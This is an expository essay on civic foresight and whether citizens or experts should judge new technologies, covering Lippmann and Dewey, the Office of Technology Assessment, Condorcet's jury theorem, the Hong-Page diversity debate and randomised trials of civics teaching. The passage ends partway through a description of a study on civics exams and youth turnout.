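# Civic foresight and public judgement in the governance of advanced technology

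## Who should judge a new technology, and how lay judgement can be tested

Civic foresight is the ability of citizens to consider the possible long-term consequences of present public choices. The term also covers practices that aim to build this ability, such as school courses, training in forecasting, and organised discussion among people chosen by lot. With nuclear power, genetically modified crops and artificial intelligence (AI), somebody has had to decide whether to permit the technology, on what conditions, and how much risk to accept on behalf of people not yet born. Specialists know most about how a technology works, but everyone lives with the results. People have long disagreed about whether ordinary citizens can judge such questions well, and much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers can test.

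### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the best-known case against relying on the public. In *The phantom public*, Lippmann (1925) compared the private citizen to "a deaf spectator in the back row" who knows he ought to follow the play but can't quite stay awake. He blamed a lack of time and attention more than stupidity. Democratic theorists, as he read them, expect an "omnicompetent citizen" with a worthwhile opinion on every public question. Lippmann followed public affairs for a living, yet he admitted that he couldn't meet this standard and had never met anyone who could, including presidents and professors of political science.

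He also went through the new civics textbooks, since education was the usual remedy. One of them spent five hundred pages on the problems of cities, banks, railways, farms and so on, and gave the pupil no rule for deciding which problem deserved his attention on a given Thursday. Lippmann's deeper objection was that public problems change faster than teachers can grasp them, so a pupil who has studied the problems of 1925 is not ready for those of 1935. The most a school could attempt, he thought, was to teach "a pattern of thought and feeling" for approaching a new problem, and political theorists had yet to work out what that pattern was. (This is roughly the gap that foresight training now tries to fill.)

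Schudson (2008) argues in *The “Lippmann-Dewey Debate” and the Invention of Walter Lippmann as an Anti-Democrat* that later scholars often misread Lippmann as an advocate of rule by experts. Lippmann's experts gather facts for elected officials and do not make policy. The public intervenes occasionally and bluntly, mostly by voting to keep a government or remove it. Lippmann also regards everyone as an outsider on most issues; a physicist, for example, is an outsider on farm credit.

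The philosopher John Dewey reviewed Lippmann's books favourably and then answered them in lectures in 1926. Schudson points out that Lippmann never replied, and the "debate" is largely a creation of writers in the 1980s and 1990s. Dewey conceded that inquiry is work for experts, but he denied that experts could know by themselves what needed fixing. A shoemaker knows how to mend a shoe, but only the wearer can say where it pinches. Dewey thought that a class of experts who stopped hearing from the public would drift into serving its own interests. Citizens therefore needed a much narrower skill than omnicompetence, the ability to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns. Dewey thought nobody could say how good citizens were at this as long as secrecy and propaganda kept the relevant facts from them.

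So the two men agreed on more than the label suggests, since both left fact-finding to specialists. They differed over what citizens would do with good information if they had it. Lippmann expected them to give it little time, and Dewey thought the experiment had never been run. (Dewey did not need the stronger claim, which some theorists of democracy make, that many ordinary judgements added together can match a few expert ones.)

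### Anticipatory democracy and the Office of Technology Assessment

In the 1970s Americans tried a version of each man's idea. Alvin Toffler, whose bestseller *Future Shock* appeared in 1970, argued that representative government belonged to the industrial age and was struggling with the number of decisions it now faced. He proposed anticipatory democracy, which *Anticipatory Democracy and Aspirational Futures* (Bezold, 2010) describes, quoting an earlier definition, as "a process for combining citizen participation with future consciousness". According to Action Foresight's *Anticipatory Democracy (AD)*, organisers across the United States ran dozens of such projects, some with hundreds of citizens and a few with thousands.

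The largest project that Bezold describes, Alternatives for Washington, drew more than 60,000 residents of Washington State into focus groups, surveys and local meetings. Participants produced eleven alternative futures for the state and voted on them. The governor then put the harder question of budget priorities to the public. Five years after the programme ended, the state budget office told Bezold's group that about 80 per cent of the recommendations were in place, although legislators had taken little part and the next governor was hostile. The figure is impressive, but without a comparison it is hard to interpret, because the state may have adopted some of the recommendations anyway. Bezold was also a promoter of the method. Projects of this kind also tend to fade. Bezold observes that a new leader often ignores a predecessor's exercise, and San's *Democratising the future* says that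 a similar project, Hawai'i 2000, built long-term thinking into policy "at least for a time".

In 1972 Congress created an agency much closer to Lippmann's design, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). According to *The Office of Technology Assessment*, a 2020 history the Congressional Research Service wrote for legislators, the agency's purpose was to give Congress early indications of the good and bad effects of technologies. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, oversaw it. Over two decades its staff and contractors produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other documents, and they set out options without recommending any.

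The office stayed out of policy, but critics still accused its staff of political bias, above all over a sceptical report on President Reagan's planned missile shield. Defenders replied that the staff had only said the technology would not work as claimed. Other critics complained that reports could take 18 months and arrive after the vote, or that other agencies did the same work. Richard Sclove made a point closer to Dewey's when he argued that the office's air of objectivity hid the value judgements involved in framing any study, and that it never developed a way to bring in the informed views of laypeople. Former staff rejected the charge that they had shut citizens out, but the participation one of them described came from representatives of organised interest groups rather than ordinary citizens.

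In 1995 a new Republican majority looking for cuts withdrew the office's funding. An attempt in the Senate to save the office, which cost $22 million a year, failed by 54 votes to 45, according to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995). The office closed on 29 September. Congress never repealed its founding statute, and the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor, later took up part of its work, producing 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019. Expert advice is therefore no more secure than public participation when the officials who receive it lose interest.

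### The deficit model

A separate argument, mostly British, concerned why the public resists some technologies at all. The "deficit model" is the view that resistance comes from ignorance, superstition and fear, so that people who understood more science would object less and agree with experts more. Critics coined the name. Nerlich (2017), in *Digging for the roots of the deficit model*, traces it to a draft paper that Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in 1988, and she had trouble finding anyone who had plainly held the view before then. The usual suspect, a 1985 Royal Society report, said that wider understanding would improve public decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made". (A reader later sent her a passage from the same report that leans the other way.)

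The main objection to the model is that people can understand a technology well and still oppose it, so more facts about the science would not change their minds. They may distrust the company or the regulator, care about different things, or know something about local conditions that the experts don't.

In surveys, people who know more about science tend to be only slightly more favourable to it. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) pooled 193 national surveys from 40 countries and estimated how far a person's score on a factual quiz predicted support for science, holding age, sex and education constant. On average, someone who scored one standard deviation higher was 0.08 standard deviations more favourable. For general attitudes to science the figure was 0.14. General knowledge had almost no relation to attitudes to genetically modified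 food, and a slightly negative one to attitudes to environmental science. When the quiz tested biology instead, higher scores were weakly associated with more support for modified food.

So ignorance explains a little of the opposition, but far too little to support the deficit model. However, these surveys compare different people at one moment, so they can't show whether learning more changes a person's views. The quiz items are also crude, since knowing that lasers do not work by focusing sound waves does little to prepare someone to judge a reactor.

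### Predicting, valuing and choosing

The deficit model takes agreement with experts as the sign of understanding. That makes sense only if experts and citizens are answering the same question, and in arguments about technology they often aren't. Three tasks get mixed up: predicting what a technology will do, deciding which outcomes matter and how much, and choosing a policy. The standard formula for expected value pulls them apart:

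EV(a) = Σ p(o | a) × v(o)

Here *a* is a policy and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. We predict *p*, the probability of each outcome under that policy, and make a value judgement about *v*, how good or bad the outcome would be. To choose between policies, we multiply *p* by *v* for each outcome, add up the results for each policy, and compare the totals.

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to license a new crop. Everyone accepts a 95 per cent chance that the crop will improve yields and do nothing else, and a 5 per cent chance that it will spread and ruin a wild relative. If better yields count as +1 and a refusal as zero, a citizen who counts the loss of the wild plant as −10 gets an expected value of 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 and would grant the licence. A citizen who counts the loss as −30 gets 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55 and would refuse. A field trial might settle a disagreement about the 5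 per cent chance, but no further study of the crop's genes will settle this one, because the citizens differ only in how much they value the wild plant.

Experts have the clearest advantage when predicting physical effects, such as how a reactor fails or how far pollen travels. Their advantage is probably smaller when predicting what firms, governments and users will do with a technology, because specialists in the technology are not specialists in how these groups behave. On questions of value, experts can point out consequences that others have overlooked, but their training gives them no special authority over how much a lost species should count, and the people who would bear a harm may know more about how bad it is. When a policy is being chosen, lawyers, economists and administrators know what a rule would cost and whether anyone could enforce it, but someone still has to tell them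 what the rule is meant to achieve.

Social scientists at the University of Wisconsin–Madison made a similar distinction for AI in The Conversation in 2023, arguing that technology leaders can say what AI can do, but that what societies should use it for is a matter for broad public debate. Their historical example also shows that the two tasks overlap. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California to set terms for research on recombinant DNA (moving genes between organisms), with almost no public input. The group thinks wider participation would probably have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have made today's gene treatments for sickle cell disease affordable. The claim about prices is a guess, but the reasoning behind it is plausible, because experts seldom forecast an outcome that nobody has asked them about.

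Pérez-Ortiz (2024) argues in *From Prediction to Foresight* that foresight is broader than prediction because it involves exploring several possible futures and discussing which would be desirable. A citizen could be good at that discussion but poor at estimating probabilities, or the reverse.

### Three tests of lay judgement

Researchers who say that citizens "match" experts may have any of three tests in mind, and a group can pass one and fail another.

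Accuracy against outcomes is the most demanding test. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80 per cent scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Scores are averaged over many questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50 per cent gets 0.25. The score also rewards honesty. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *f*, the expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which is lowest when *f* equals *p*, so exaggerating in either direction worsens the score on average.

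The score can't be calculated until the outcome is known, so nobody can yet score a forecast about 2070. It also barely distinguishes between forecasts of rare disasters. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and another at 5 per cent, and it does not happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0025. Their fivefold disagreement about the most important event barely affects their average scores. Forecasts can also change events. Pérez-Ortiz warns of predictions that help to bring about what they predict. A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will also look like a mistake afterwards.

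Agreement with experts is quicker to measure because no one has to wait for outcomes. It works well enough as a test where the facts are settled, but badly where experts are divided or share a blind spot, and worst where the question combines facts with values. The citizen who refused the licence above agreed with everyone about the probabilities, but a survey with only the question "should we license this crop?" would have recorded her as disagreeing with anyone who said yes. A fair test has separate questions about the likely effects and how much they matter.

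The remaining test assesses the quality of people's reasoning: whether they learned the relevant facts, gave reasons, dealt with objections, and changed their minds because of evidence rather than because of the loudest participant. It is the only one of the tests that applies to questions of value, which have no outcome to check and no expert answer to match. However, somebody, usually an academic, has to decide what counts as good reasoning, and a group can reason carefully and still make a bad forecast.

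### From judgement to steering

Even excellent lay judgement cannot steer a technology by itself. People must learn about the technology, judge it well, and express that judgement in a form officials can use, and governments must then act on it. If each of these four steps succeeded seven times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed about one time in four. Evidence that one step succeeded is easily mistaken for evidence that they all did. The 80 per cent figure from Washington State, for instance, concerns government action and does not show whether the 60,000 participants had judged well.

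Much of the evidence on whether citizens can learn and judge comes from mini-publics, groups of citizens chosen by lot to resemble the population, who learn about an issue and discuss it. The main formats are these:

- A citizens' assembly meets over several days or weekends and writes recommendations.
- A citizens' jury or panel does similar work with fewer people, usually in less time.
- A consensus conference, a format from Denmark with a long record on technology questions, has a small lay panel question experts and write a joint report.
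- A deliberative poll surveys a random sample before and after balanced briefing and discussion, ideally alongside a control group that gets neither. Its product is a measured change of opinion, with no joint recommendation.

The OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* distinguishes twelve models of citizen deliberation and draws on close to 300 cases. An OECD database (2023) holds more than 600. The OECD recommends that members, who are chosen by lottery, hear from experts and interested parties, weigh the evidence with the help of facilitators, and then draft recommendations in their own words. The public authority does not have to accept the recommendations, but it should reply to each one and give its reasons. The process teaches nothing to the millions of voters who were not selected.

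## The theory of when many ordinary judgements match a few expert ones

Dewey asked only that citizens be able to judge what other people's findings meant for them. Some later theorists of democracy make the bolder claim that a large group of ordinary people can be right more often than a small group of experts, even though each member knows less. They rely on a few mathematical results about aggregation, which means combining many separate judgements into one. Most of the mathematics is undisputed, and people mainly argue about whether real voters resemble the voters in the theorems.

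### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the first of these results in 1785. He imagined n people voting between two options, one of which is correct (n is odd, to avoid ties). Each person picks the correct option with the same probability p, which is greater than ½. The votes are also independent, so learning that one voter is right tells us nothing about the others. The majority is right if at least (n + 1)/2 of the voters are right, which happens with probability

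P(n) = Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Condorcet's theorem is that P(n) rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

If 101 voters are each right with probability 0.55, their majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, the figure is 99.9 per cent. As the group grows, the share of correct votes settles near 55 per cent and becomes less likely to fall below half by chance. But if each voter is right with probability 0.45, a majority of 101 is right only about 16 per cent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

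A larger group can therefore make up for its members' lower individual accuracy. Five independent experts who are each right 80 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 94 per cent of the time. About 245 independent citizens who are each right 55 per cent of the time do equally well.

Mixing the two groups can lower accuracy. If six of those citizens join the five experts with equal votes, the majority's accuracy falls from 94 to 88 per cent, and it takes roughly 180 citizens to get back to 94. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats such differences in competence as the main threat to the idea that bigger groups do better, since each newcomer helps to cancel other people's mistakes but may lower the average competence. Accuracy also depends on how competence is distributed. Three jurors who are each right 70 per cent of the time give a correct majority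 78 per cent of the time. *More, better or different?* (2024) recalls an older theorem by Hoeffding, under which the best jury with the same average has two members who are always right and one who is right 10 per cent of the time. Its majority is always correct because the first two outvote the third whenever they disagree.

Condorcet used his model to argue for wide participation. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) mentions that he also advocated free and equal public education. His support for education fits his argument for participation, because a large electorate is an advantage only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.

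### What shared errors do to the result

Independence is the harder assumption to defend. A secret ballot does not ensure it, because people who never influence each other can still be wrong for the same reason. They may have read the same misleading report or learned the same flawed way of thinking about the subject.

Suppose the public evidence about some technology is sound four times in five. Each voter is right with probability 0.6 when the evidence is sound and 0.35 when it is misleading. Each voter is still right 55 per cent of the time overall, as before, but a majority of 101 is now right about 78 per cent of the time. No electorate can do better than 80 per cent, because a large one is almost always wrong when the evidence misleads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sums up the general result by saying that the group "cannot beat the facts".

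We might rescue Condorcet's theorem by treating votes as independent once we hold the shared evidence fixed. That is often reasonable, but then each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong whatever the evidence, and this fails when the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia describes this as a basic tension between independence and competence, and its preferred theorem does not conclude that large groups are almost certain to be right. If voters face helpful evidence more often than equally misleading evidence, larger groups still do better, but only up to a ceiling.

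Copying does even more damage. In a standard model, each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability and otherwise judges independently. Suppose voters copy the leader 30 per cent of the time, and that the leader and voters judging independently are each right 55 per cent of the time. When the leader is wrong, each voter is right with probability 0.7 × 0.55 = 0.385, so the majority is nearly always wrong too. A majority of 101 voters, which would be right 84 per cent of the time without copying, is now right about 55 per cent of the time, no more often than the leader alone. In a very large electorate, the same happens once voters copy more than about one time in eleven.

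Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates the opinion-leader model into ordinary correlations. In the example above, the correlation between any two voters is only 0.3² = 0.09, so a researcher looking at the votes might not notice anything wrong. A low correlation is also not enough to predict how well a group will do. According to *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026), Kaniovski showed in 2010 that groups with identical pairwise correlations can have very different majority accuracies, depending on how the dependence arises.

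### Averaging guesses

Many questions about technology call for a number, such as the chance of an accident or the cost of a ban. For these there is an identity that always holds, with no assumption about independence. Let θ be the true value, sᵢ each person's guess and c the average guess. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)².

The crowd's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the variance of the guesses. If sᵢ is one person's guess, c is the average guess and θ is the true value, then that person's error, sᵢ − θ, equals (sᵢ − c) + (c − θ). Squaring this and averaging over all the guesses gives the result. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average add up to zero.

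Suppose the true value is 40 and three people guess 10, 20 and 60. The average guess is 30, which misses by 10, while the two closest guesses each miss by 20. The individual squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average 566.7. Subtracting the variance of the guesses, 466.7, leaves 100, which is the squared error of the average guess.

It follows that a crowd is never worse than its average member, in terms of squared error. It can easily be worse than its best member, because averaging removes the errors on which people differ but leaves the error they share. Adding 50 to all three guesses makes them 60, 70 and 110. The variance is still 466.7, but the crowd's guess is now 80 and its squared error is 1,600. The person who guessed 60 is closer.

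Scott Page, an American social scientist who popularised the identity, has sometimes treated its two terms, average error and variance, as though we could adjust them separately. Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, objects that both depend on the same guesses, so raising the variance usually raises the average error as well. More disagreement therefore does not in itself make the crowd more accurate. If the person who said 60 in the first example says 150 instead, the variance rises from 467 to 4,067, but the crowd's squared error also rises, from 100 to 400.

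We can use the same reasoning to compare citizens with experts. Suppose each guess is the truth plus a shared error b and an individual error with standard deviation σ, and the individual errors are independent. The expected squared error of the average of n guesses is then b² + σ²/n. Let both groups share an error of 5, with a σ of 30 for citizens and 10 for experts. A thousand citizens get 25 + 0.9 = 25.9, and four experts get 25 + 25 = 50, so the citizens win easily. If the citizens' shared error is 8, however, they get 64.9 and lose, and another million citizens would not help. With enough people, the citizens' individual ignorance hardly matters, and the comparison turns on whether their shared error is smaller than the experts' total error. (How large these errors are in practice is a matter for measurement, and forecasting studies supply some figures.)

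### Does diversity trump ability?

Condorcet's theorem assumes that people judge without conferring, whereas Lu Hong and Scott Page studied groups that work on a problem together and concluded that "diversity trumps ability". Their paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004) begins with a computer simulation. They placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each one a random value between 0 and 100. The problem solvers were simple search rules, each made of three different numbers from 1 to 12. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) checks the point one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a team, the next solver starts where the last one stopped.

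Hong and Page ranked all the possible solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best team averaged 92.56 and the random team 94.53. The top solvers tended to use the same numbers, so they got stuck in the same places. In one typical run, though, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so diversity had only a small difference in ability to overcome.

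They also proved a theorem, under four assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver can always find the best solution alone.
- Wherever one solver is stuck short of the best solution, some other solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

Suppose one group consists of the N₁ best of N solvers drawn at random, with repeats allowed, and another consists of N₁ solvers drawn separately at random. The theorem is that, with probability one, there are values of N and N₁ for which the random group beats the group of the best. Page applied the result to hiring, and in *Making the Difference* he recommended diversity to companies on similar grounds.

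In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, the mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) replied that the theorem is wrong as stated and trivial once corrected. The proof also requires that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise a solver may move to a different solution that is no better, and the group can get stuck short of the best one. Thompson explained the corrected version with a die whose six faces each stand for a solver, with number 1 the best. Fifty rolls almost certainly produce a group containing all six solvers. Keeping the best fifty of 10,000 rolls almost certainly produces fifty copies of number 1. Under the model's rules for teamwork, fifty copies do no better than one, so the theorem compares everyone in the pool with its single best member, and it is unsurprising that the whole pool does better. In practice, an employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant, and ten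 people painting a house would divide the work.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result, but she attributed it to randomness. Teams she built to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the median random team.

Most defenders of the theorem have conceded little. Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, although he thinks her point about randomness is valuable. He would fix the gap with a tie-breaking rule. Romaniega answers that choosing between two equally good solutions doesn't help if nobody knows how to get from either of them to the best one. Singer (2019), in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability*, argues that diversity does explain the result, provided we measure it properly.

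The most useful reply to Hong and Page changes the problem the solvers face. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) first repeated the simulation on 1,000 random landscapes with teams of nine, and the random team won 97.6 per cent of the time. But a solver who excelled on one landscape was no more likely than any other to excel on the next, so Hong and Page's "best" solvers were just the luckiest. When Grim and colleagues made neighbouring points similar in value, solvers who did well on one landscape became more likely to do well on others, as we normally expect of experts. Teams of experts then usually beat the more diverse teams.

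I think Thompson is right about the theorem, which is of very little use to anyone choosing a committee. The simulation result is sound but narrow. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* (Reijula and Kuorikoski, 2022) replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that we can't reliably use these models to tell when.

### Landemore's argument for including everyone

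The political theorist Hélène Landemore built a defence of democracy on these results in her book *Democratic Reason*, and in 2026 she proposed a citizens' assembly on AI. *Why the Many Are Smarter than the Few and Why It Matters* (Landemore, 2012) gives a short version of her defence, which divides democratic decisions into two stages. People first discuss a problem and look for solutions, which resembles Hong and Page's searching, and then they vote, which resembles a collective prediction about which solution is best. In her view, both stages benefit from cognitive diversity, meaning differences in how people see and reason about a problem. She argues that including everyone is the easiest way to get enough diversity, because nobody knows in advance which problems will arise or whose way of thinking will help.

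She illustrates this with the film *Twelve Angry Men*, in which one doubtful juror starts a discussion that persuades the others to acquit. Each juror contributes something the rest had missed. The film illustrates well how discussion can work, but its outcome was scripted, so it is not evidence that real discussions go this way.

Landemore concedes that her argument fails when citizens share a prejudice, because majority rule then amplifies the mistake. She thinks the worst case is unlikely, since it requires citizens who are both inaccurate and alike, and a free society encourages dissent. The crowd-error identity is less reassuring, because a crowd can disagree widely and still be far from the true value, as with the guesses of 60, 70 and 110, if most of its members err in the same direction.

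Romaniega mainly objects that Landemore takes ability for granted. In Hong and Page's theorem, nobody ever makes a solution worse, and the random group always agrees unanimously on the best answer. Landemore accepts that real deliberation rarely produces unanimity. Romaniega proves a rival theorem in which members can block each other and one member of the more diverse group makes a solution worse in just one situation. The more diverse group sometimes gets stuck, while a more able and less diverse group always succeeds. He doesn't think his theorem describes society either, but uses it to show that a small change in the assumptions reverses the conclusion.

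### The case against the electorate

Critics of democracy attack the assumptions about voters one at a time. The economist Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that voters have little reason to become informed, because one vote almost never decides an election. This is called rational ignorance. Suppose the better policy is worth £5,000 to a voter, and her vote has a one in 10 million chance of deciding the result. Her expected gain from voting correctly is a twentieth of a penny, which is less than the value of a minute spent reading.

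The calculation changes if she cares about other people. If the better policy is worth £100 to each of 50 million citizens, the same tiny chance is worth £500 to the country, and more if future generations count. Someone worried about the long-term risks of a technology may therefore have a good unselfish reason to study it. Downs's argument is also much weaker in a citizens' assembly, where a member is one of perhaps a hundred people and has time set aside for learning.

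A large electorate can choose correctly even when most voters don't know the answer. If a tenth of voters know it and the rest toss coins, the average voter is right 55 per cent of the time, and a large electorate is almost certain to choose correctly. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. It fails if the uninformed voters lean far enough towards the wrong answer. If they are right 44 per cent of the time instead of 50, the average falls to 49.6 per cent and a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong.

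The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that uninformed voters' errors do not cancel out, because they tend to lean the same way. He compared the American public's answers to an economic survey with those of professional economists, and found that the public was more suspicious of markets and foreign trade, more attached to preserving jobs, and more pessimistic. The gaps remained after he adjusted for differences in income and ideology. Caplan's explanation, which goes further than Downs's, is that a voter has no reason to give up a comforting false belief because voting on it does her no harm.

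This is the most serious of the objections because it concerns shared error, which adding more people can't remove. Its weakness is that Caplan measured agreement with expert economists, who may share errors of their own. On a question like trade, there is at least a long record to argue over.

Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, stressed in *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013) that voters know little about basic facts of government, and that this has changed little even as people have spent longer at school. Defenders answer that voters can get by with cues, such as the position of a party or group they trust. Cues save effort, but they also make voters rely on opinion leaders again. Somin proposes smaller and more local government, so that people can "vote with their feet" by moving somewhere better run. People who choose where to live get what they choose, so they have a reason to learn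 about their options. This might work for a local ban on a crop, but it offers little protection from an engineered virus or an unsafe AI system, which can harm people wherever they live.

### Who would pick the competent?

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan argues that citizens have a claim to competent political decisions. We would think it unjust to convict someone on the verdict of a jury that had ignored the evidence, and an election also imposes its result on people by force. Brennan therefore argues that we should consider epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, which might mean requiring voters to pass a test or giving extra votes to those who pass one.

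In a later exchange with Brennan, quoted by Romaniega, Landemore answers that discussion filters out bad contributions, so an uninformed participant will at most slow it down. She adds that an epistocracy would eventually need the people it had left out. Romaniega thinks that not knowing which problems will come up is instead a reason to choose able people, who are more likely to cope with them. Neither shows how often discussion removes bad ideas, though experiments can examine this.

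The philosopher David Estlund grants that some people judge better than others, but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of excluding people without a university education, who might be just as competent as those who remain. Exclusion could also make voters more alike. If graduates share a blind spot, removing everyone else may lower the majority's accuracy even though it raises average knowledge.

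Romaniega prefers a milder scheme in which everyone keeps at least one vote and more competent people get extra weight. His *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) proves that, if we know nothing beforehand about voters' competence, a large electorate of independent voters is very unlikely to meet Condorcet's conditions, but almost surely meets them when votes are weighted well enough. The weights need not be perfect, but they must track competence, and the proof doesn't address who should set them or how to stop a governing party from setting them to its own advantage.

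A new technology also raises the question of what competence to test. An exam on how reactors or language models work would favour engineers, many of whom earn their living from the technology. Knowing how it works is also only part of judging what to do about it.

### A technology without precedent

All these arguments assume that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. Whether a crop will spread to wild relatives within twenty years has such an answer, but whether to license the crop has one only if people agree on what they want. Hong and Page assume this agreement, since their solvers all rank every solution in the same way. The theorems therefore apply much better to the predictive part of a decision than to the choice as a whole.

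Nobody may yet be able to answer a question, even a predictive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses cases in which all the available evidence leaves the truth open. In such cases, neither a million voters nor the ten best specialists can be reliable, and a group does better to report wide uncertainty than to vote yes or no.

With a familiar technology, we can check whether people tend to be right. Engineers have seen bridges fall, and the public has seen which warnings proved false. Before the first nuclear power station opened, nobody had such a record for nuclear power, so nobody could directly check whether p was above or below one half. The same is true of experts, whose confidence may come from success on problems that only look similar.

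Independence is also likely to be weak. Few people have direct experience of a new technology, so most people learn about it from the same films, news reports and company announcements. Copying a shared source one time in eleven is enough to make a large electorate as fallible as that source, and it's hard to believe the public copies less often. Specialists share textbooks, funders and employers, so a panel of twenty may provide far fewer than twenty independent judgements.

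The lack of feedback weakens the argument from diversity in particular. In Hong and Page's model, solvers can check at once whether a new point is higher than the old one, so a weak solver can do no harm. People discussing harms that may appear in thirty years can't check a proposal this way. They can still notice contradictions, factual mistakes and people whom everyone forgot to consider, and a varied group will probably notice more of these. But they may also talk each other out of a correct view and never find out. Discussion gives every member the same sources, so it can improve each person's judgement while making the members' errors more alike.

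In work by Grim and colleagues, skill carried over when new problems resembled old ones. This helps to explain why specialists should predict a technology's physical effects better than its uses, since the way millions of people will use something new may resemble nothing on record. That is a reason to doubt the specialists' advantage on questions of use, but it does not show that the public is accurate.

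If citizens and experts err in opposite directions, their combined judgement can be more accurate than either group's alone. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* describes Ladha's 1992 result that negative dependence between groups can raise a majority's accuracy even when some voters are poorly informed. Suppose the public overstates a risk by 20 points and the developers understate it by 10. The average is only 5 points too high. Without outcomes to check, an organiser can't know that the errors are in opposite directions. She can collect people's estimates before they talk, and choose speakers who disagree and rely on different evidence, but none of this will reveal a mistake that everyone has made.

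## Trials of teaching civics, science and AI to the public

Teaching might make voters more likely to be right, and in Condorcet's model even a small gain can tip a large electorate from wrong to right. But lessons might also fail to improve judgement, or give everyone the same mistake. Most of the relevant trials took place in schools and concerned civics, the study of how government works. Researchers usually measured knowledge, which is easy to test, and less often reasoning or participation.

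### What civics lessons change

According to the Hoover Institution, only eight American states in 2024 let students finish high school with neither a civics course nor a civics test. Good evidence on what these courses achieve is scarce.

The most informative trial took place in ten public high schools in an eastern state. In *Does Knowledge of Constitutional Principles Increase Support for Civil Liberties?* (2011), Green, Aronow and colleagues randomly assigned 59 classrooms, with about 1,200 students, to either their usual civics course or a version with 21 extra lessons on the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the US Constitution. The lessons used court cases and current events, relied heavily on discussion, and took about six weeks to teach.

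Shortly after the course, students who had taken the added lessons correctly answered 1.2 more of the 15 questions on civil liberties. That is about half a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to roughly the 69th percentile. A year later their lead was 0.8 of a question out of 18, and after two years it was too small to distinguish from zero. Their support for civil liberties such as free speech did not change in any of the three surveys.

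Yet in those surveys, students who knew more about civil liberties also supported them more, with a correlation of 0.30 in the first year. From that correlation alone, a researcher might have concluded that teaching the Constitution makes people tolerant. If knowledge caused the whole correlation, a gain of half a standard deviation in knowledge should have raised support by about 0.15 standard deviations. The trial could have missed such a small shift, since the first survey measured support with only three questions. But the later surveys, which had more questions, showed no sign of an effect either.

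A different kind of lesson did change attitudes. *Never Again* (2019) describes a randomised trial with 865 middle and high school students, some of whom visited a Holocaust museum with their school. The visit increased their historical knowledge and their desire to protect civil liberties. Perhaps students care more about a right once they have seen what happened to people who lost it, but the two trials differ in too many ways to be sure.

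Learning facts doesn't necessarily help people reason with them. *Does Civic Education Impact Primary-School Students' Civic Outcomes?* (Acris, Ganimian and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in 140 public primary schools in Liberia. Half of the schools, chosen at random, received new civics textbooks, two days of teacher training and regular monitoring visits. After one school year, their pupils, aged about 13 on average, scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on civic knowledge than pupils in the other schools. The gain was mostly in recalling facts. Pupils did no better at applying or reasoning about them, and were no more active in the everyday civic life that the textbooks encouraged. Their teachers used textbooks for 55 per cent of class time, compared with 15 per cent in the other schools, so the gain in recall isn't surprising. This sort of teaching does little to address Lippmann's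 worry, in 1925, that schools would prepare pupils for yesterday's problems.

Many American states have relied on civics exams. In *Testing Civics*, Campbell and Niemi (2016) found modest evidence that these exams raise knowledge where students need them to graduate. The effects were stronger among Latinos and immigrants, whom the researchers expected to hear less about American politics at home.

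A newer exam seems to have done little to raise turnout among young people. From 2015 the Civics Education Initiative, a lobbying campaign, persuaded 18 states to adopt some version of a test based on the 100 questions that the government uses for prospective citizens. Jung and Gopalan (2023), in *The Stubborn Unresponsiveness of Youth Voter Turnout to Civic Education*, compared the change in turnout in 15 states that introduced the test with the change in 34 others, using 36,627 survey responses from citizens aged 18 to 22 and covering the presidential elections from 1996 to 2020. Their method, difference in differences, assumes that turnout in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the test, as it roughly had before.

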